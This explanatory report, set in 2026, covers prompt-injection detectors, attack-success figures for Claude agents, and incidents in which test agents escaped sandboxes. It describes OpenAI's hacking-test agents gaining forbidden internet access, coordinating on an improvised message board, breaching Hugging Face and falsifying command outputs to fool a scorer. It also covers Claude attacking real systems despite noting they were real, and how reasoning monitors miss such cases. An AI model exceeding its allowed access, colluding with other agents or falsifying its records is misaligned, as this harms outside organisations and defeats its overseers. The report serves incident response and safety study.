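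The easiest defence to install is a small classifier that reads each input before the agent does and withholds anything that looks like an injection. Liu (2026) compared 15 of these detectors on three test collections in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. AgentDojo simulates agents doing tasks such as banking and travel, and τ-bench simulates agents handling customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming questions.

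Liu ran the correct sequence of steps for each agent task without a language model and recorded what the tools returned, so that this material was certainly harmless. He then planted published attack texts in the simulated data, ran the same steps again and labelled as injected every output that had changed.

The first two columns of figures below show false alarms on AgentDojo at each detector's normal setting. For the other three columns, Liu set each detector to flag 1% of the harmless material in that collection and measured the share of injections it found.

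| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Found, AgentDojo | Found, τ-bench | Found, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
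| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. One false alarm is enough to stop a task, and a task in AgentDojo involves 3.5 outputs on average, so flagging 29.5% of outputs blocked 59.8% of tasks. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, an agent that reads 100 pages for one task would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Since injections are rare, most alerts would be false. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that developers should judge detectors at low false-positive rates, because a detector with acceptable overall scores may still block too many legitimate requests to be usable.

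A detector's success on one collection was a poor guide to its success on another. Liu's explanation is that detectors work on material in the same form as their training examples. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside database records. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other instructions, so having seen the wording did not help. Horizon-Labs was trained on injections inside documents and tool outputs, and Liu found none of the test attacks in its training data.

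*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) attributes one detector's reported false-positive rate of 0.5% to training and test examples that came from the same distribution. This is a reason to distrust very low error rates that developers measure on their own data.

An operator can also use a general-purpose language model as the detector by giving it the user's request and asking whether a document contains text meant to make the assistant do something else. Liu's two models detected between 54% and 78% of the injections in the agent tests at a 1% false-positive rate. The wording of the question can greatly change the result. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that one model caught 11% of injections with 1.4% false positives under one wording, and 93% with 18.9% false positives under another.

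Other detectors, known as *probes*, read the agent model's internal numbers instead of the text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for them on a standard test. But on applications outside the training data, a probe flagged 57% of "clean twins", harmless counterparts of the injected conversations. Adding such twins to the training data reduced the share to 22%, which is still too high for a service that withholds whatever the probe flags.

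The attackers in Liu's tests could only use fixed texts from public collections and could not react to the detector. He also set each threshold on the same data he used to measure detection. He therefore regards his detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker, but they may also change on real web pages, which are messier than the simulated records.

### Attacks on the whole agent

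A missed injection does no harm if the model ignores it, so developers also measure how often attacks on the complete agent succeed. Some of their tests give the attacker many attempts. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that tried known techniques, combined them and adapted as it went, with 100 attempts in each test environment. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's *system card*, or published safety report, for Opus 4.6. The newest results in the table come from the July 2026 system card for Opus 5, as summarised in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

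| Claude model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Browser, 100 attempts | 8.0% without added safeguards, 1.4% with them |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% without added safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% without added safeguards, 57.1% with them |
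| Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% (5.5% for Opus 4.8) |

The tests differ, so the rows don't form a single trend, but Opus 5 clearly improved on Opus 4.8 in the same Gray Swan test. No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, though it is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Resistance also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded most of the time given enough attempts.

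Attackers who had 100 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of the 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The observed rate is probably lower because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

These figures measure resistance rather than detection. A model can ignore an injection without raising an alert, so the operator may not learn of an attack until an attempt succeeds. Even a mediocre detector can help. If it flags half of all attempts and its misses are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 99.9% chance of being flagged at least once, and the operator can respond before the hundredth. The real chance is lower, because an attacker who keeps sending similar texts might evade the detector every time.

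### Limiting what a manipulated system can do

Suppose a company's email assistant receives 1,000 injected messages. A detector that finds 82% of them lets 180 through, and if the model follows 2% of those, about four attacks succeed. The number could be higher, because an injection that gets past the detector may also be more likely to work on the model. But if the assistant can pay only approved suppliers, none of these attacks can send money to anyone else, even though the detector missed them.

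Liu therefore describes a detector as a filter to combine with such restrictions. Google does this with the AI agent in Chrome. The agent can interact only with sites relevant to its task, and users must confirm critical steps. A separate model, isolated from web page content, checks the agent's proposed actions, while a detector looks for threats in real time.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, scans web pages for attacks while its agent is already working, so that users don't have to wait. The scan must therefore finish before the agent does something irreversible. According to The Decoder, detection in Perplexity's evaluation fell to 76% for multilingual attacks, so the agent's actions also need limits in case the scan misses an attack.

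A bank can protect itself against disguised card fraud in the same way. If it limits each card to €500 a day, a thief who fools the model completely can still take no more than €500 a day from that card. A lower limit would reduce the loss further but block more honest purchases. Too many confirmation steps can cause the same fatigue as too many alerts.

Restrictions on actions do not help when the harm is in the answer itself. An assistant that can only read and reply may still give a customer false refund terms because of an injected instruction. In that case, the bank has to recognise the injection or check the answer.

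## What did the 2026 incidents with AI agents show about warnings that are not acted on?

After a detector raises an alert, people have to decide what to do about it, and companies seldom publish those decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in unusual detail in the summer of 2026, after AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack, and ran them without some of the safeguards used in their products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often products misbehave, but the companies' accounts make it possible to follow alerts from the first sighting to the response.

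OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | Who knew | What they decided |
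|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board that agents had improvised; forbidden internet access | An internal team at OpenAI | No decision on record |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | OpenAI's on-call staff | The run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage of the server that supplied agents with software, then an alert; signs of an intruder with administrator rights | OpenAI's incident responders | Take the server offline, cancel the agents' credentials and rebuild |
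| 7 July | No new alert on record | – | Resume the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | An intrusion into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI | Hugging Face shut the intruder out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure, which named no culprit | The public | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's responders | Stop the ExploitGym runs |
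| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Both companies | Tell Hugging Face and block the test completely |
| 21 July | – | The public | OpenAI disclosed its part |

### Three warnings before the attack

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team at OpenAI knew this, but the company's report does not record whom that team told or whether anybody considered stopping the tests.

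The on-call staff who handled the alert of 27 June found that the scanning came from ExploitGym agents, which were using the software server both to exchange messages and to move through the network. The staff still advised that the run could continue, and OpenAI does not give their reasons. One possible reason is that the scanning looked routine for this test, since a model that has been told to hack will probably scan networks.

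The staff also did not know that agents had gained administrator rights on the server the evening before. Responders discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents had generated so much traffic that the server failed. By then, the run that the staff had allowed to continue had lasted another eight days.

The response to the outage was much firmer. Responders rebuilt the server within hours of taking it offline, closed the flaw they had found and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes the software. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier, and another team almost six weeks earlier. The responders therefore repaired the server but did not treat the agents' cooperation as a separate problem. OpenAI resumed the tests on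 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and set up a new message board that afternoon.

OpenAI's monitors raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. People investigated both, and the tests went on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. From 8 to 13 July, the agents attacked another company without OpenAI noticing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. That is a fair description of the attack period, but it fits the earlier weeks less well.

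### How OpenAI found out

The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. Even a same-day response can be too slow to prevent such actions.

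The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, and that its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. The request had revealed that the two companies were investigating the same incident, a connection no monitor had been set up to detect. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. It dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July instead of 17 July, but its sequence otherwise agrees with the report.

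Shutting down the models took longer than deciding to do so. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July, they found another version still running and shut that down too.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though it had no advance warning and did not know who the intruder was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model reads the security records from the company's systems and tries to separate real signs of trouble from routine noise. Correlating several of these signs exposed the intrusion.

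Correlating unusual events helps staff separate intrusions from harmless activity. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, and on any day each has a 1% chance of an unusual login, a 1% chance of starting an unfamiliar program and a 1% chance of sending data to a new address. Staff would have about 30 such events to investigate a day. If the three are independent, all of them will occur on the same server by chance only about once in 1,000 days, whereas an intruder may well cause all three within an hour. But they may not be independent, because a routine software update can also cause all three. Hugging Face has not published how many false alarms its system raises.

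Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the intruder's actions, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. The commercial models it tried first had refused to help, because the records were full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. It advises others to choose and check such a model before they need one.

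*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later. It covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute. Hugging Face could reconstruct them partly because it had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they were using while it was fighting the intrusion.

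Hugging Face did not end the attack until two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that signals had been waiting for someone to read them, though Hugging Face has not said so. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, and the company has not said whether staffing affected its response.

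### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

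These findings confirm the scale of the attack, but not OpenAI's account of its own decisions. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, and nearly all the material they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its internal team saw in May and what its on-call staff decided in June. Its admissions are easier to believe because they are embarrassing, but it may still have left things out.

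The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the model that did most of the hacking. There was also far too much material for them to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack.

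The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents succeeded in falsifying their records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had replaced the recorded output of a command with something false. The cases they noticed were small, obvious tests, and seemed aimed at deceiving an automatic scorer rather than people. But a monitor or investigator relying on such records could miss more skilful falsification.

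### Anthropic's search of old test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

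In all three cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company noticed until the review.

The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. But in four of those six transcripts, the model wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real system, and it continued the attack. OpenAI's staff had received alerts and let the tests go on, whereas Anthropic had no monitor that would have flagged these statements to anyone.

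The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months. In a further assessment, published on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the agent had overlooked a set from runs with internet access. Staff came across this set, which contained the incident, in August while gathering material for METR.

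Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents is a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic designed this one knowing what the four looked like.

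Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of model alignment, because Claude had appeared to believe it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic had relied too much on what the model said it believed. Anthropic attributes both the missed incident and the hasty explanation partly to its wish to disclose quickly. The early disclosure let the affected organisations start repairs in July instead of September.

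METR will also investigate these incidents, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. Its initial agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with the investigators. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received the same level of access to internal systems as employees.

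### Would the new monitors have caught these incidents?

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Before the incident, this monitoring had focused more on the coding agents its staff used than on research tests. OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

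The claim is plausible, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and showed no sign of trying to alter that reasoning, even while they tried to falsify the record of their actions. But the claim was made in hindsight, about a system whose designers already knew what had happened. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the system, and a monitor that pages staff about every suspicious piece of reasoning in a hacking test would flag a great many harmless runs along with this attack.

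An earlier page would have given OpenAI more than a day's warning, but it already had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, which people investigated. The earlier page would have helped only if staff had then stopped the run, so OpenAI has also changed its rules on when they must do so.

In Anthropic's tests of its new monitors, those that can block an action while the model is working caught the behaviour reliably, but those that read the chain of thought afterwards missed one of the three incidents that Anthropic had studied in depth. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. Its reasoning repeatedly stated that everything around it was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Monitors that read the chain of thought can therefore fail when the model's account of its situation is wrong,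 even if the model is not trying to hide anything.

### How the affected organisations found out

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. On 30 July it was still trying to reach the third, and by 9 September it had notified everyone affected by the four incidents. Without Anthropic's review, these organisations might never have learned of the intrusions, and so would have had no reason to change the credentials that Claude had obtained.

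Hugging Face, by contrast, found the intrusion itself and warned the public on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. It did not yet know who was responsible or whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It advised all users to replace their access tokens, reported the attack to law enforcement and promised to contact affected parties directly as required. The later timeline that Schneier quotes lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. Replacing tokens therefore proved unnecessary for most users, but waiting for certainty would have left any stolen tokens usable.

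OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the connection and nine days after the break-in began. It had told JFrog about the first flaw much more quickly, within about a day of the flaw's discovery. The agents had also used accounts or systems belonging to other outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, and a user of another service that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI's report describes the effects on both but does not give the date when OpenAI informed them.

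In another case, according to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. The story does not make clear whether OpenAI had told the sites' owners privately.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has collected 44 cases in which large companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many similar cases remain unreported. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such events and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones.

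## What should happen between an alert and a decision to stop the system?

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to its source and let the test continue. Two months later, the company was still working out which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and how to respond to each. Other organisations have the same gap. Rao and colleagues heard the complaint that plans for a detected anomaly are unclear, and one workshop participant did not know whether to report odd model behaviour through the same channel as a security flaw. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Writing incident response plans ranked third for value relative to effort.

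Some guides exist. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) covers computer security in general. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts it to AI. The US government's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, but it mainly covers how organisations share information with the government and one another.

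### From alert to review

Put together, the NIST and coalition guides describe a path of eight steps:

1. *Confirm the signal.* Check that the monitor itself works, and compare what it found with written criteria for an incident and with known causes of false alarms.
2. *Grade the severity.* NIST suggests looking at how important the system is, what has stopped working, which data are exposed, how far an attacker has got and how hard recovery will be. The worst case goes first, whichever alert arrived first.
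3. *Name an owner.* One person leads the response. In the coalition's sample plan, an engineer takes the model offline, but an incident commander answers for the decision and consults the lawyers.
4. *Contain the harm*, even if nobody knows the cause yet.
5. *Preserve the evidence*, if possible before containment destroys it.
6. *Find the cause*, and look for the same fault in other systems.
7. *Restore the service.* Check the backup before using it, test the repaired system, then watch it closely.
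8. *Review what happened.* The coalition recommends a meeting within one to two weeks, and every improvement needs an owner and a deadline.

The order of these steps is flexible. Staff may need to contain an obvious attack before rating its severity, and NIST now advises sharing lessons as soon as they emerge, because recovery often takes weeks or months.

Containing an incident can destroy evidence. Clearing an assistant's memory may stop it from following a planted instruction, but it also deletes the instruction. The coalition therefore recommends copying the model's weights and any stored documents first. On 5 July, OpenAI took its compromised server offline, which stopped it from doing more harm, but kept the storage so that it could still be investigated. Some security teams let an intruder continue in a controlled environment to learn more. NIST warns that delaying containment in this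 way can be dangerous and advises involving the legal department beforehand.

### How AI incidents differ from other security incidents

A security team may not consider an AI failure its responsibility. NIST's guide covers only cybersecurity and defines an incident as a breach of security policy or an unauthorised threat to information or systems. Ordinary drift hardly fits that definition, although it can cost a bank as much as a theft. The coalition also counts drift, biased decisions and harmful answers as incidents. A bank that uses NIST's definition needs to decide who handles these other failures, or the alerts will go to a team that closes them.

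The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) compares AI incidents with NIST's guide. One of the two further gaps it finds is that a language model's answers vary. A failure may therefore be impossible to reproduce, so the original text, instructions and settings have to be on file already. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that investigators need records of decisions, such as who approved a change and which risks they accepted.

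Second, it is hard to know what to isolate. Security staff can disconnect an infected laptop, but a bad answer may come from the model, a document it looked up or an outside service. If staff can't tell which, they may shut down everything. In one of the institute's invented examples, a hidden instruction in a report makes a company's AI agent ship goods in the middle of the night. The model's developer finds nothing wrong with the model, and the firm that supplied the service reports an unexpected command. The company still doesn't know the cause, so it goes back to manual work.

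The institute proposes recording which components contributed to each result, and building them so that staff can switch each one off separately. This seems sensible, but the support for it comes from imagined scenarios rather than trials. It also has to be done at the design stage, since nobody can add a missing switch during an incident.

### Containment options and their costs

| Option | What it costs | When it fails |
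|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the previous model | Recent improvements; the old model may be out of date | The fault is in the data feed, or the old model has it too |
| Use a simpler fallback, such as fixed rules | More errors than a healthy model makes | The rules read the same faulty inputs |
| Send cases to people | Staff time and slower decisions | There are more cases than people can check |
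| Restrict an agent's tools | Users have to do those tasks themselves | The harm is in the answer itself |
| Freeze retraining | The model gradually goes out of date | The model has already learned from the bad data |
| Switch the model off | Everything the model was good for | Nothing safe takes its place |

Human review is the first option to run out of capacity. Reviewing the bank's 10,000 daily payments at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours, or about 208 people working eight-hour shifts. People can take over part of the traffic, such as foreign payments, if the alert shows which part is affected.

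Freezing retraining for a few days does little harm, so it can be the default response to any unexplained alert about data. The bank keeps collecting payment records but sets them aside until someone has checked them. A freeze that lasts for months would leave the model unprepared for new kinds of fraud.

For language-model systems, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends measures that depend on the system's design: disabling an agent's tools, resetting an assistant's memory or separating its sessions, and quarantining a suspect source of documents.

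Operators need to define in advance what "switching off" means. If a bank switches off its fraud model, it must still answer the card network about every payment, so it has to either let payments through unchecked or refuse them. Temporary measures also need an end date. NIST distinguishes between emergency workarounds that must be removed within hours, temporary ones that may stay for two weeks, and permanent solutions. Anthropic's workaround of December 2024 stayed in place for eight months and hid a second fault throughout.

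### A stopping rule

Let $p$ be the probability that an alert reflects a real fault, $H$ the harm that stopping would prevent if it does, and $C$ the cost of stopping. If the system keeps running, the expected loss is $pH$. If it stops, the bank pays $C$ whether or not the fault was real. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$pH > C,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose the bank handles about 42 foreign payments an hour and its model usually flags 4% of them. At 06:00 on a Monday, a monitor raises an alert because the model has flagged only two of the 250 foreign payments since midnight, when it would normally flag about ten. Chance alone would produce a count that low in about one six-hour period out of 400. Six of this monitor's last 20 alerts were real faults, so the on-call engineer starts with $p$ at 30%.

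If the fault is real, an extra €600 of fraud gets through every hour. The engineer can do three things about it, besides nothing:

| Response | Fraud prevented per hour if the fault is real | Cost per hour | Worthwhile if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask customers to confirm foreign payments in the bank's app | €420 | €60 | 14% |
| Have investigators check every foreign payment | €540 | €280 | 52% |
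| Refuse all foreign payments | €600 | €2,000 | Never |

At a 30% chance of a fault, the app check is worth switching on before anyone knows what is wrong, but checking every payment by hand is not. Even if the fault were certain, checking by hand would be the second choice after the app check, because it would prevent only €120 more fraud and cost €220 more. Refusing foreign payments always costs more than the fraud.

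The monitor's false-alarm rate affects the rule through $p$. In the earlier example of a classifier looking for malicious requests, about 1% of alerts were true. A stop would then have to prevent more than about 100 times as much harm when the alert is true as the stop itself causes, so it makes sense to block the flagged request but not to shut down the service.

Estimating the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. A new monitor has no record from which to estimate $p$. The effects of stopping, such as lost sales and angry calls, are immediately visible and fall on the organisation that decides, while much of the harm from running a faulty system may fall on other people. If the bank leaves its customers' losses out of $H$, following the rule will keep the system running for too long.

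### When harm grows quickly

In the bank's case, both the fraud and the cost of the response grow at a steady rate, so the threshold is the same whether the investigation takes one hour or ten. The harm from an intruder can grow much faster, because each stolen password gives access to more systems.

Suppose stopping a system costs €200 an hour, and staff need some time to find out whether an alert reflects a real fault. In one case, a real fault does €500 of damage every hour. In the other, it does €100 of damage in the first hour, and the hourly damage doubles each hour after that.

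| Time needed to investigate | Cost of stopping meanwhile | Total harm, doubling every hour | Stop first if $p$ is above: steady harm | Stop first if $p$ is above: doubling harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | €200 | €100 | 40% | Never |
| 4 hours | €800 | €1,500 | 40% | 53% |
| 8 hours | €1,600 | €25,500 | 40% | 6% |
| 12 hours | €2,400 | €409,500 | 40% | 0.6% |

If harm accumulates at a steady rate and most alerts are false, staff can reasonably investigate first and stop the system if they find a fault. If the harm keeps doubling, investigating first is acceptable for an hour but ruinous overnight, so the default should be to stop unless someone can quickly rule out a fault. The person on call seldom knows how fast the harm is growing, which is a reason to set a time limit in advance rather than leave it to their judgement during the incident.

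### When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping a system can also harm people, so a faulty model should be compared with whatever would replace it rather than with a perfect model. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model correctly warns of ten patients a day, eight of whom staff would have noticed in time without it. A fault now makes the model miss half of its cases. If missed cases were the only consideration, switching it off would be a mistake, because it still helps one patient a day whom staff would not have caught in time.

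A different fault would lead to the opposite decision. If the model starts to produce 100 false alerts a day and each takes a nurse ten minutes, the alerts take up about 17 hours of nursing time a day and risk causing alert fatigue. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in this situation.

The rule $pH>C$ still applies, but $C$ now includes the harm to patients who go without a warning, and both sides must be in the same unit. A hospital can lower $C$ by preparing a replacement in advance, such as a nurse's checklist at every shift change. It can also stop only part of the system, for example by suspending alerts on the wards where they have gone wrong. If a model directly controls a treatment, such as a pump's dose, cutting it off without a safe fallback setting could do more harm than most faults.

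### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

In August 2026, OpenAI published new rules for its research and testing. They apply to alerts from the monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions:

- The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
- The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour of any day. That person can end the experiment.
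- If the teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule requires staff to have a reason for letting a run continue. In June, the run continued because they saw no need to stop it. The rule fits the arithmetic above, since pausing a test does little more than waste computing time and delay the company's work, while the harm from an escaped agent can grow quickly, as it did in July. $C$ would be much higher for a product with millions of users, so the same rule could be too strict there.

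If both periods run to their full length, an hour passes between the first sign and the pause. On 11 July, Hugging Face's servers first gave away confidential settings at 04:38 UTC, and live passwords were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. An hour would have been too slow to prevent that. It would have been fast enough for what came next, because the agents did not run their first command on a Hugging Face server until 16:07. On 19 July, an alert at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 13:03, well before the agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43. (That alert came from a network security tool, so this assumes that OpenAI treats such alerts in the same way.)

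The decision to stop a run depends largely on what counts as a false positive. The alert of 27 June was accurate, but staff who consider scanning normal for a hacking test could still close such an alert as a false positive and let the run continue. When OpenAI published its report, it was still preparing a severity scale that specifies the response each behaviour requires, and clearer rules on who may pause a test and who may approve restarting it. It was also preparing a tool to halt tests across the whole company and a mechanism that ends a test if nobody answers the page.

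### Automatic stops and human decisions

That last mechanism would take the decision away from people only when they fail to make one. A fully automatic stop acts within seconds, at any hour. People may be unable to keep up with a fast system, a problem that Rao and colleagues found in the literature on live monitoring. But an automatic stop also acts on every false alarm, and it can be abused. If switching off the fraud model means letting payments through, a gang that learns how to trigger the stop can get fraudulent payments through.

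The cost of those false alarms is a fair guide to what to automate. The bank's monitor of foreign payments checks four times a day and raises a false alarm about once in 400 checks, or every 100 days. If each false alarm switches on the app check for two hours, the bank loses €120 each time and less than €450 a year, which is cheap enough to automate. Automatically refusing all foreign payments for the same two hours would cost €4,000 each time, so a person should make that decision.

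NIST recommends a similar mixture, in which software takes some containment steps automatically and staff can choose others. The stop control has to work while the system is misbehaving, whether a person or software triggers it. The AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control channel with higher privileges than the AI system. OpenAI's agents had stolen monitoring credentials, and they might have been able to interfere with a stop command that relied on those credentials.

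### One alert from start to finish

The bank's alert came at 06:00. What follows is what a prepared team would do with it.

At 06:05, the engineer on call begins containment by switching on the app check, because 30% is above the 14% threshold, and freezing retraining. The bank retrains its model every night, so without the freeze the next version would learn from whatever has gone wrong.

At 06:15, the engineer confirms the alert. The counter that feeds the monitor is working, the mix of countries is the same as on other Mondays, and the model is flagging domestic payments at its usual rate. A fault in the model file would probably have affected domestic payments too, so the problem is more likely to be in the data for foreign payments. The bank defines an incident as any fault that lets fraud through for more than an hour, so the engineer declares one.

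*06:20, severity and ownership.* The system is important, but only a tenth of payments are affected, no customer data have leaked and recovery looks simple, so the incident is level two on the bank's four-level scale. The engineer leads the response and can use the app check without asking anyone. Refusing payments would need approval from the head of fraud operations, whose phone number is in the plan.

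At 06:30, to preserve evidence, the engineer saves the live model's inputs and scores and the versions of all the software involved before changing anything else.

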